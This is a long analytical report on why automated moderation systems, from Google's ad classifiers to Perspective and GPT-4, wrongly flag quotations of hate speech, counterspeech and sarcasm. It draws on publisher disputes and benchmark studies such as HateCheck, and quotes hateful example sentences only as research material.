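Smith conceded that Google had "an arguable point" about one post, an article by Ames. It included a photograph of a jihadist holding up a severed head, which somebody had blurred, though perhaps not enough. Ames said the argument didn't depend on the picture, and the site removed it.

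Naked Capitalism also calculated a "false positive rate" of 12.5% by counting the duplicate entry and the category page as two errors out of 16. This is not an error rate for the classifier. The duplicate was Ames's article, so the site counted the most defensible flag on the list as a mistake because it appeared twice. A false positive rate is also the share of all acceptable pages that a system wrongly flags. If all 14 flags were wrong, and the list was complete, Google wrongly flagged 14 of about 20,000 posts, or 0.07%. Smith's complaint about the penalty is stronger, because 14 mostly old posts put all of the site's Google advertising at risk.

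Smith's experts were sure that a program made these decisions without human help. They argued that no person would list the same post twice or flag a category page, and that nobody could review 20,000 posts and their comments. Smith added that labels such as "HARMFUL_HEALTH_CLAIMS" look like data fields. The argument about volume is convincing for the first search through the site, but a person could have checked the results afterwards. The labels are weak evidence, because a human reviewer who picks a category from a menu produces the same data field.

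The duplicate may not have come from Google. One reader suggested that the advertising agency had introduced it while copying the data by hand, which would also explain some uneven formatting. Smith replied that the agency had taken the site's objections back to Google and would have checked its own work first. That is reasonable, but the public evidence is still the agency's copy of what Google sent.

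Smith knew of one other publisher who had received such a list, though without a threat to the whole site. Google withdrew the flags that this publisher showed to be wrong and eventually explained its remaining objections, which were "all about comments, not the posts proper". That remark concerns the other publisher's site and doesn't explain Google's flags at Naked Capitalism. In a follow-up post on Naked Capitalism, *Matt Taibbi* (2024), Smith reports that the publisher gave in on the rest and insisted on anonymity, apparently for fear that the flags would damage his reputation, so outsiders can't check his case.

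Smith argues that penalising comments does little for advertisers. Most of the site's ads are near the top of the page, and the lowest slot, which often stays empty, is close to at most the first three comments. A reader may take several minutes to get from an ad to a comment far down the thread. This is a good objection to treating the hundredth comment like the headline, but it is weaker for the sniper song, which was the first comment and would have been near an ad if the lowest slot had been filled.

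Smith asked the agency to find out which passages Google objected to, but had no answer when the site published its account. Google didn't respond to questions for the Racket News article either. Both accounts date from March 2024, and neither establishes whether Google carried out its threat.

### Techdirt

Techdirt, a technology policy blog, had a similar dispute over an article on why nobody can moderate content well at a large scale. The site's *Google Says Our Article On The Difficulty Of Good Content Moderation Is... Dangerous* recounts that Google removed ads from the article in 2018 for "dangerous or derogatory" content. Techdirt asked for a review, and Google restored the ads the next day. Some weeks later Google flagged the article again, and this time the review upheld the flag.

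The site's founder, Mike Masnick, reread the article and found some swearing, but nothing that threatened or disparaged anyone. He guessed that a program had searched for terms such as swear words, "holocaust" or the name of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, then passed the article to a badly paid reviewer who had 5 to 30 seconds to decide. Two reviewers working that way could easily reach different conclusions.

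A reader suggested under the post that the comments on the original article were another possible explanation. The article had attracted some wild ones, and more may have appeared between the two reviews. If so, Google's reviewers could have judged different content at the same address. Masnick's explanation is plausible, but rereading the article can't confirm it.

In the summer of 2020 the notices began to arrive daily, often several times a day. According to Techdirt, Google's list had 25 addresses on Friday 31 July, 18 on Saturday morning, 22 on Sunday morning and 27 on Sunday evening. Google added and removed addresses without explanation, including some it had marked "must fix". One of those did not exist and led to the site's front page. Google also marked Techdirt's tag pages for "Google" and "content moderation", which collect the site's posts on each subject, as "dangerous or derogatory".

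The tag pages are useful evidence because they group many posts together. A page that gathers years of writing about content moderation will probably contain a lot of quoted abuse, so a system that judges a page by its worst passage would be likely to flag it. This is only a guess about the cause, and it can't explain the non-existent address. Techdirt would also have struggled to "fix" a tag page, because its contents change whenever somebody publishes a new post with that tag.

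Google then told the company that managed Techdirt's advertising that it would expel the site by the end of August. It also accused Techdirt of disguising ads as articles, which Masnick denied. Around the same time, readers complained that ads from Google were making their computers overheat. Techdirt itself took down all its outside advertising, partly because the flags had taken up so much of Masnick's time, but finally because of the faulty ads.

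### ZeroHedge and The Federalist

In two cases from June 2020, involving the financial website ZeroHedge and the conservative magazine The Federalist, Google said publicly that comments were the problem. Both had published disputed articles about the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The articles cited against them included a ZeroHedge piece linking Black Lives Matter to the CIA and a Federalist piece blaming "left-wing anarchists and antifa groups" for looting, according to the Free Speech Project's *Google Ads reprimands publications for racist content in wake of Floyd protests*.

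Google gave CNBC a different explanation, saying it had banned ZeroHedge from its advertising platform because the comment section consistently broke the rule on dangerous and derogatory material. ZeroHedge deleted the offending comments, introduced moderation and appealed. CNBC's *Google says Zero Hedge can run Google ads again after removing 'derogatory' comments* (2020) reported that Google had let the ads return by 14 July.

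The Federalist received a warning but kept its advertising. Google told The Verge that the issues with the magazine also concerned its comment section, and that the magazine had removed racist comments. The Federalist turned off its comment section soon afterwards.

These cases are better evidence of Google's policy than the others because Google itself named the comments as the violation. But they are poor evidence of misreading, since The Verge describes the deleted comments as racist and nothing in these accounts suggests that a classifier misunderstood them.

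### Political bias or routine error

Many of Naked Capitalism's readers believed that Google or the US government had targeted the site for its politics. Taibbi was more cautious, but suggested in Racket News that Google might be giving its systems "politically charged instructions". Smith wondered whether Google had flagged the technology category page because it listed articles critical of the company. The tags do concentrate on political subjects: vaccines, elections, Ukraine and Gaza.

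Smith nevertheless rejected the idea that anyone had singled out the site. Other publishers had received similar lists, and most would quietly delete a few old posts. But Smith remarked that a visibly terrible AI system would give Google "plausible deniability" if the company did have a political agenda.

Masnick had answered the same accusation in 2020, when politicians claimed that Google had punished The Federalist for its opinions. Techdirt had often criticised Google, and Google had flagged Techdirt's tag page about the company, but Masnick saw no sign of retaliation. He said that "tons of websites" received such notices all the time and that Google was bad at moderation. The flag on a non-existent address supports his view, because there was no article there for Google to object to.

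Google says that it applies its policies "consistently and fairly across all publishers", that advertisers don't want to appear beside such material, and that publishers can appeal. But its policies aren't neutral on some questions. Google prohibits health claims that contradict "authoritative scientific consensus" during a major health crisis, as well as claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. A site that often discusses those subjects will get more wrong flags than most, even if no one at Google dislikes it.

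Routine error therefore seems more likely than bias to explain most of these flags, but the cases don't rule out bias. To test for it, a researcher would have to compare flags on sites that cover the same subjects from different political positions, and only Google has that data.

### How far these reports can be trusted

Publishers have an interest in making the flags look absurd. Naked Capitalism depends on its readers for money, and Techdirt asked for donations in both of its posts. But both sites published enough detail for readers to question their accounts. Smith disclosed the gory photograph, the vaccine debate under Sethi's article and the limits of the spreadsheet, which a publisher who wanted only to embarrass Google could have left out.

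Unreported cases are harder to correct for. A publisher who loses ads over a genuinely racist comment has little reason to write about it, so published cases will exaggerate the share of flags that are wrong. But Smith's anonymous contact also kept quiet about wrong flags, so published cases understate the number of mistakes. Google flagged 20.5 million pages as "dangerous and derogatory" in 2025. A handful of angry blog posts is compatible with one in a thousand of those flags being wrong, which would be 20,500 pages, or with half being wrong, which would be more than ten million.

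A publisher could try to identify the cause of a flag by deleting the suspected passage and requesting another review. One attempt wouldn't be conclusive, because Google changed its verdict on a Techdirt article that Masnick hadn't edited. The publisher would need to repeat the test on many pages and leave some of them unchanged for comparison. Google could much more easily name the passage, as it seems to have done, after some pressure, for Smith's anonymous contact.

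The cases date from 2018 to 2024, and both the rules and the systems have changed since. Google introduced its "sensitive event" rule for publishers only in early 2024, around the time Naked Capitalism received that tag for a 2022 article. Newer systems may be better at recognising a quotation or a parody, but Google's figures for 2025 don't show whether they are.

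## Tests on quoted and condemned hate speech

Publishers such as Naked Capitalism and Techdirt could only guess which passage had caused a flag. Researchers avoid that problem by choosing the texts themselves. They give a classifier sentences that plainly condemn hate speech and count how many it flags as hateful.

### Quotations among ordinary mistakes

Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) published an early count in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*. They trained several classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles, and combined them into one system. They also trained a version on about 25,000 tweets, and then read through the mistakes the classifiers made.

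The system wrongly flagged 1,581 Wikipedia comments as toxic. Van Aken and colleagues read 200 of these and found that 17% quoted or referred to abuse. In one, an editor reports removing an antisemitic remark: "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment". Of the 58 wrongly flagged tweets, 8%, or about five, quoted or referred to abuse. Swear words were far more common, appearing in 60% of the Wikipedia sample and 77% of the tweets.

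The 17% is a share of the system's mistakes. It is not an error rate for quotations, because the researchers didn't count the quotations that the system classified correctly. They also judged that 53% of the 200 Wikipedia comments labelled harmless were in fact toxic, so by their count fewer than 100 were false positives.

The annotators had trouble with quotations too. Some of the system's apparent misses were comments that only quoted somebody else's abuse. One told a colleague that "there is never a reason to refer to another editor as 'an idiot'". The system was right not to flag this comment, but its decision counted as an error because the annotators had labelled the comment toxic. A classifier trained on many such labels would learn to flag people who object to insults.

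### HateCheck

To measure how often systems misjudge quotations, researchers need a collection with many of them. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,728 short English texts and sorted them into 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. To choose the abilities, they read earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and that the system then flags them.

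Two of the tests cover this complaint. One has 173 texts that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful". The other has 141 that refer to hate more loosely, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting". Each is a small variation on a hateful text elsewhere in the collection, so a classifier that only recognises hateful phrases will do well on the hateful texts and badly on the denunciations. Five annotators checked every text, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

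Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. They made two by training BERT, an early language model, on two collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial: Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives their results, converted to the share of texts each classifier flagged as hateful.

| Classifier | Hateful texts | Denouncements that quote hate | Denouncements that refer to hate | Neutral statements about a group |
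| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, first collection | 75.5% | 73.4% | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| BERT, second collection | 65.5% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 41.3% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 84.4% | 81.6% | 15.9% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 20.2% | 20.6% | 0% |

A perfect classifier would flag all of the hateful sentences and none of the others. Perspective flagged denouncements almost as often as hate. The hateful phrase raised the score, and the condemnation around it did little to lower it. The names of the groups can't explain this, since Perspective flagged only 16% of neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims". It also flagged 96% of sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

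The first BERT model flagged neutral statements even more often than denouncements, so its mistakes may have little to do with quotation.

SiftNinja flagged the fewest denouncements, but only because it flagged so little overall. It caught 9% of the hateful texts and flagged more than twice that share of the denouncements. Slurs in some of the denouncements may explain the higher rate, since SiftNinja caught half of the hateful texts that contained slurs and few of the others.

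These error rates are reliable for the texts that Röttger and colleagues wrote, but many of those texts differ only in the group they name. The researchers wrote most of them as templates and filled each template with seven different groups, so the 173 quoting texts probably come from about two dozen sentences. The texts in HateCheck also average only nine words, so the quoted hate takes up much of the sentence. Röttger and colleagues flagged everything that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the 0.8 threshold that Coral's comment software used, Perspective would have flagged fewer denouncements but also less hate.

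*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the collection to ten languages and keeps both tests of denouncements.

### Replies written by people

Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on more natural texts. They used hateful statements with replies by human experts, and false claims about Covid vaccines with replies by social media users and recruited volunteers. A good classifier should flag the original statement but not the reply.

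| Classifier | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, attacks on identity | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained for hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/90, so the hate speech test must have had about 90 statements and 90 replies. GPT-4's 8.9% is eight wrong flags. Gligorić and colleagues give a margin of error of five percentage points, so the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is too small to rely on. The difference is clear in the much larger misinformation test, where GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies and GPT-3.5 Turbo 22.1%.

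Both studies tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which wrongly flagged 84% of the quoting denouncements in HateCheck but only 21% of the expert replies. This is probably partly because the replies repeat less of the hate. For example, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" takes three words from a complaint about Islam in schools, none of them hateful in itself. Gligorić and colleagues may also have used a higher threshold, or the hateful statements in their study may have been subtler, since Perspective missed a third of those statements but only a tenth of the ones in HateCheck.

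Perspective's error rate for quotations depends on how much hate the writer repeats, how bad the repeated words are and how much else the text contains, so neither 84% nor 21% applies to quotations in general.

### Does missing the mention cause the wrong flag?

A classifier could flag a reply because it mistakes a mention for a use, or because of something unrelated. To investigate this, Gligorić and colleagues also had the language models classify each text as using hateful or false language or only mentioning it. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation for uses.

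They then compared results on the two tasks. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but only 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. The researchers conclude that mistaking mentions for uses leads to wrongful flagging.

That result combines hate speech and misinformation, and nearly all the evidence comes from misinformation. The rates were 16.0% and 4.2% for misinformation and 12.5% and 6.9% for hate speech. The hate speech rates fit four wrong flags in each group, and a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Even the misinformation result is only a correlation, because a confusingly worded reply could cause both mistakes.

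GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of the seven replies to hate that contained quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 that didn't (7.2%), even though quotation marks ought to help. If quotation marks made no difference, at least two of the eight mistakes would still fall among the seven quoting replies about 12% of the time.

The misinformation replies show the same pattern on slightly better evidence (25.0% against 9.8%, with about 20 quoting replies). But this doesn't show that the quotation marks cause the difference. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people tend to quote the worst language word for word to distance themselves from it, so the quoting replies probably contain harsher words. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same replies with and without the marks.

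### Differences between target groups

The error rate also depended on whom the original hate had targeted:

| Target of the hate | Replies wrongly flagged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Replies wrongly flagged by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewish people | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| People of colour | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Muslims | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| LGBT+ people | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Disabled people | 4.0% | 0% |
| Women | 2.4% | 1.2% |
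| Migrants | 0.4% | 0.8% |

These figures must come from a larger collection than the main test, since 90 replies cannot produce a rate of 0.8%. Some groups were still small. A single mistake in 11 replies would produce the 9.1% rate for people of colour.

Gligorić and colleagues suspect that the models treat the mere mention of some groups as unacceptable. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also better at catching real hate against some of the same groups. It caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people and only 54% of those about migrants. It may have applied a lower threshold to antisemitism, which would produce more correct flags and more wrong ones. A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the model caught 96% of the hate against disabled people while wrongly flagging only 4% of the replies. The severity of the hate may also differ between groups.

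For misinformation, the researchers compared the words in replies that the models flagged with those in replies they didn't flag. According to their discussion, the flagged replies contained more vaccine terms, such as "mRNA" and "gene", while the others contained strong rejections, such as "fake" and "lying". They conclude that loudly condemning a claim is less likely to get a reply flagged than politely correcting it. But the definitions printed with the word lists label the two groups the other way round. If those definitions are right, the models flagged the loud condemnations and accepted the polite corrections. Both versions are plausible, so the word lists can't be used as evidence until someone reruns the comparison.

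### Explaining mention in the prompt

If models flag counterspeech because they fail to distinguish mentioning hateful language from using it, explaining the distinction should help. Gligorić and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined use and mention and told the model that text mentioning hateful language is not necessarily hateful. The prompt also gave worked examples and instructed the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language and then whether it was hateful.

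| GPT-4's prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Real hate caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With the instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With instruction, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four fifths of the wrong flags. This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation between the two tasks, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the model the same. It is not conclusive, though, because step-by-step reasoning could reduce all kinds of mistakes.

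The exact figures need some caution because 1.6% is not a possible result for 90 replies, where one mistake is 1.1% and two are 2.2%. Reducing the original 8.9% by 82.6%, the relative improvement that Gligorić and colleagues report, gives 1.6%, so they seem to have measured the improvement on different texts. The evidence that the prompt reduces wrong flags is still convincing, particularly because the full prompt also reduced GPT-4's wrong flags on replies to misinformation from 10.2% to 4.2%.

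With the full prompt, the model wrongly flags about seven fewer of every 100 replies but misses two more of every 100 hateful statements. On a site with more than about three hateful posts for every reply, the prompt would cause more errors than it prevented. The site's owner might still prefer to use it, depending on which mistake does more damage.

The trade-off was much worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. With the full prompt, its wrong flags on replies to misinformation fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% less real misinformation. It seems to have classified too many things as mentions. People who spread hate could also exploit such a prompt by presenting hate speech as a quotation, and Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that writers can use mention to hide what they mean.

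### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results say little about the best models of late 2026. Newer tests give conflicting answers.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three freely available language models given a prompt but no training examples. All three did worst on denouncements that quote hate. On average, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 93.8% of them, Flan-T5 84.8% and Mistral 76.6%. Llama-3 flagged only 8% of neutral statements about groups, so the presence of a word like "Muslims" or "immigrants" alone does not explain its errors.

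Language models released between 2022 and 2024 did about as badly on these sentences as Perspective had in 2020. Mistral did much better, with an error rate of 42.1%, when the denouncement referred to the hate without quoting it. The other two models also improved, but by less.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) found the opposite in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, a study of misogyny in Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Their main test has 72 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns or mentions the same slur. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both sentences correctly. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that flags every slur gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.

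Yadav and Bhardwaj first tested five simple classifiers, most of which learn from word patterns. They hid the slur, so the classifiers had to rely on surrounding words such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "stop". The best one classified more than 90% of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only about four pairs in five. It missed some abuse but flagged no condemnations. But when the task also included misogyny without slurs, the best classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations.

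A leading language model, which Yadav and Bhardwaj do not name, then classified all 416 sentences in the collection correctly. But the model had helped create the test and had information about how it worked. The researchers call the score an "optimistic ceiling" and warn against concluding that language models have solved the problem.

Some of the test's labels are also questionable. One sentence labelled misogynistic translates as "She was called", followed by the slur. That sentence could easily come from a news report, and a newspaper would not want a moderator to label it misogynistic. The language model marked two sentence patterns of this kind as borderline, because they report a slur without condemning it, but still gave them the researchers' label.

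Models may also score well on HateCheck because its sentences were in their training data. The texts and their labels have been public for years, and researchers still use them to test current models, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). A good result would therefore not show that a new model can interpret a quotation it has never seen.

The poor scores from 2025 come from older models, and the perfect score from 2026 comes from a model that helped write the questions. The leading models probably now handle short, explicit condemnations well, because even GPT-4 did so with a better prompt. It is much less certain whether they can reliably handle a slur in a neutral news report.

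### Wrong flags with nothing to quote

Language models also flag harmless comments that contain no abusive words. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected comments that human annotators had not labelled as toxic, offensive or hateful. They separated the comments that contained an offensive word from those that did not, then asked GPT-4o whether each one was toxic.

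| Collection | Wrongly flagged, with offensive words | Wrongly flagged, without offensive words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) |
| IsHate (several platforms) | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) |

An offensive word made a wrong flag far more likely. But most comments don't contain one, so comments without offensive words still produced many of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute roughly half of the mistakes to these comments, though the counts in the table add up to 42%. The share falls to 24% if GPT-4o rates toxicity from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counts as a flag. On news sites, the setting closest to the cycle-lane article, the two shares are 70% and 52%.

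Some of these flags may not be mistakes. IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, while GPT-4o judged toxicity. An ordinary insult such as "Cyclists are turnip-brains" is toxic without being hate speech, so GPT-4o could be right to flag it. This difference probably explains part of the 73%.

To find out what else triggers the flags, Wang and colleagues asked three models to describe who might have written each short comment and in what situation. The situations involved arguments, conspiracy theories and politics more often for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for comments they had correctly accepted. Race made little difference. These invented stories are weak evidence of why a model flagged a comment, as the researchers stress, so they also ran a more direct experiment.

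Researchers added an introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". With a neutral introduction, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 0.98% of the comments. The rate rose to 1.36% with a Democratic speaker and 2.14% with a Republican one. GPT-4's rates were 0.60%, 0.60% and 0.76%, respectively. The effect is real, but for GPT-4 with a Republican speaker it amounts to only eight extra comments out of 5,000. It fits the complaints of publishers who write about politics, but it is far too small to explain them.

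*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, was between 3.8 and 12.7 times as likely to flag an almost certainly harmless comment if the comment contained at least three words such as "you" or "your". When the researchers rewrote harmless forum comments in the third person, the share that Haiku flagged fell by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points.

This matters for counterspeech because people who object to hate usually address the person who wrote it. "You should be ashamed of what you said about your neighbours" quotes nothing, but it has the feature that misled Haiku. So when a model wrongly flags a reply that quotes hate, the quotation is not always the cause. None of the tests of quotation separates the effect of quoting from the effect of this feature.

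### Why quotations may barely affect the average

One large study found almost no effect of quotation. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied 104 hate forums on Reddit in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*. They used a language model to find replies that opposed hate and measured their toxicity with Perspective. This counterspeech was less toxic than the hate speech, but its average score was 88% higher than that of other replies in the same forums.

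The researchers knew about Gligorić and colleagues' work and suspected that Perspective might be reacting to quoted hate. They deleted block quotations from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored everything again. The average scores hardly changed, so they concluded that people mention hate speech too rarely for it to distort the result much.

Their examples support another explanation, that much of the counterspeech really was rude. One reply was "ok incel" and another began "You're a dipshit". Perspective correctly scored these as toxic, even though both replies opposed hate.

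But the check would have missed many mentions. Hickey and colleagues removed only block quotations and a short list of slurs. "Stop saying immigrants are scum" would have gone through unchanged, because the quotation is part of the sentence and "scum" is not a slur. The language model that selected the counterspeech may already have excluded some replies that quoted abuse because it mistook them for hate speech. The study shows that block quotations and common slurs don't explain the high scores, but it gives only weak evidence that mention in general is rare.

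HateCheck's high error rates can be correct even if replies rarely quote hate speech. Suppose people write 1,000 replies opposing hate, and 20 of them quote it. A classifier wrongly flags 84% of the quoting replies, as Perspective did in HateCheck, and 10% of the rest. It wrongly flags about 17 quoting replies and 98 others, for a total of 115, compared with 100 if it flagged quoting replies at the same rate as the rest. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%, although the classifier gets most of the quoting replies wrong.

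Now suppose the replies come from a group that documents abuse, and 500 of the 1,000 quote it. The same classifier would wrongly flag 420 of those and 50 of the others, or 47% in total. The group would lose almost half of its posts, but a platform that looked only at its average error rate would see a minor problem.

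## Studies of sarcasm and satire

A person who quotes abuse repeats somebody else's words. A sarcastic writer uses their own words but means something different by them, often the opposite. Two invented comments under the cycle-lane article show how this can cause both kinds of error:

- "We're so lucky to have cyclists. Do explain red lights to them, slowly, with pictures."
- "Hear, hear, Councillor Hale! Cyclists are vermin, and I won't sleep until the police have seized my grandmother's tricycle."

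The first comment uses only polite words but treats cyclists as idiots, and a classifier trained to recognise insults would probably miss it. The second calls cyclists vermin to make fun of Hale, and the same classifier would probably flag it.

Readers can tell from the exaggeration that the second writer is being sarcastic, since nobody seriously wants the police to seize a grandmother's tricycle. The other cues are outside the comment. Anyone who knows what Hale said, or can see the message the comment replies to, can also tell who is being mocked, and regulars may know that the writer cycles to work.

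### Sarcasm on television news

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether Perspective, which was trained on online comments, could measure incivility on television. They used 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from *Hannity* on Fox News, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *PBS NewsHour*. One person marked passages that seemed notably civil or uncivil. An assistant then chose 219 snippets of about 200 words, some around those passages and some at random.

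Two other people rated the tone of each snippet on four ten-point scales, including polite to rude and calm to agitated. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil). The two raters' scores typically differed by about one point.

| Programme | Average human rating of snippets (1–10) | Average Perspective score of snippets (0–1) | Uncivil passages per episode, marked by a person | Passages per episode that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher |
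| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People found MSNBC less civil than PBS, while Perspective rated PBS as less civil. The average snippet scores of 0.15 and 0.17 are too close to mean much, but the counts per episode show a clearer difference. The human reader marked about four times as many passages on MSNBC as on PBS, while Perspective flagged nearly five times as many on PBS as on MSNBC.

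Sarcasm explains part of the gap between the human ratings and Perspective's scores. After President Trump proposed fireworks for the Fourth of July, a speaker on MSNBC predicted that he would next claim to have invented rap music. The raters gave that snippet 7.63 for incivility, but Perspective gave it only 0.10. A Fox snippet that called journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" had a similar human rating, 8.13, but a Perspective score of 0.80. Hede and colleagues reread the low-scoring MSNBC snippets and confirmed that they were uncivil "in a sarcastic, indirect way".

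Ordinary news vocabulary explains another part. The researchers put 2,671 words from the programmes into five harmless sentences, such as "They whispered WORD to themselves". Some inoffensive words, including "Muslim", "women", "killed" and the name "Dick", led Perspective to score at least one of the sentences 0.5 or higher, so a sober report of a killing could score higher than a sneering remark. Words like these appeared in 196 segments on PBS but only 55 on MSNBC.

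The test is also relevant to quotation, because all five sentences mention the inserted word rather than use it. Even so, 54% of the 65 offensive words the researchers tried raised the score of at least one sentence above 0.5.

The study is good evidence against using average Perspective scores to compare news programmes. It is weaker evidence about moderation, because Jigsaw designed Perspective to find comments that would drive people out of a conversation, and a joke about fireworks might not do that. Hede and colleagues also didn't label the snippets for sarcasm, so their figures don't measure how much of the reversal sarcasm caused.

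### Sarcasm in hate speech

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) measured the effect of sarcasm more directly in *SarcasTraps*. They collected 479 entries about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and refugees. The entries came from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate speech and, separately, for sarcasm.

One user answered the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?" by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do, which the annotators labelled harmless sarcasm. Under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, another user called the refugees "our brothers" and asked whether they shouldn't enjoy the sea after such a tiring war. The annotators labelled this comment sarcastic hate.

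Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained two language models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two Turkish hate speech collections. They also gave two large language models a definition of hate speech but no examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and recall in their paper.

| Classifier | Plain hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | Harmless plain entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
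| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTurk, first collection | 79% | 37% | 14% | 15% |
| BERTurk, second collection | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, first collection | 68% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, second collection | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

All the trained classifiers caught sarcastic hate less than half as often as plain hate, but sarcasm substantially raised the rate of wrong flags for only one of them. GPT-4.1 still caught most of the sarcastic hate, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, about twice its rate for plain entries. Many of the language models' wrong flags were on sarcastic political criticism.

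Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each of the four classifiers five times, and all 20 versions missed the same 23 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. Random variation in training therefore doesn't explain those 23 misses.

The sarcastic and plain entries are different texts, so they may differ in more than sarcasm. The error rates also won't apply to an ordinary comment section, because the researchers looked for discussions where hostility was likely.

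Teaching a classifier about sarcasm may help. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (2025) reports fewer false positives from a classifier trained on sarcasm before hate speech.

### How newer models compare with people

Large language models released in 2026 still make many mistakes with indirect comments. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 4,735 questions about ironic and playful comments from four Chinese platforms. Each question gives a comment, the conversation before it and five possible interpretations. People answered 90.8% of a random sample correctly, while eight language models averaged 68.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.7%. The best model score, 81.4%, came from Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model.

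The way the researchers made the test may explain this odd ranking. The same eight models drafted the questions, which people then checked, and each model's score excludes the questions it drafted. GPT-5.5 answered 95% of Claude's questions correctly but only 31% of Llama's. The scores therefore probably depend heavily on how a question is written, so they are weak evidence that Qwen understands irony better than GPT-5.5.

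Under a news story about a person with Down syndrome who became a lawyer, a commenter sneered at "the age of grand correctness". DeepSeek interpreted the comment as praise for the lawyer, and a moderation system that made this mistake would leave the contemptuous comment up. GPT made the opposite kind of mistake with "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across", a light joke about an advertisement for religious visas. It interpreted the joke as serious moral criticism, so a system relying on that reading might remove it.

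Other tests only measure whether a model can tell if a text is ironic. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model given no examples correctly labelled 99% of ironic tweets but only 6% of non-ironic ones, because it called nearly everything ironic. Asking it to reason step by step raised the second figure to 37%. A GPT model labelled 74% of all the tweets correctly. An LLM moderator that called text ironic as readily as Gemini did would let through a lot of sincere abuse.

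*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse than people on irony with ordinary prompts but matched them when the prompt drew on theories of how speakers imply meaning.

### Who decides what is sarcastic

To score a classifier, researchers need to know which texts are sarcastic. They can collect posts with a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which is easy but unreliable. They can also ask outside readers. For *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), five to seven crowdworkers judged each of 10,003 replies, using their own idea of sarcasm. A third option is to ask the people who wrote the texts.

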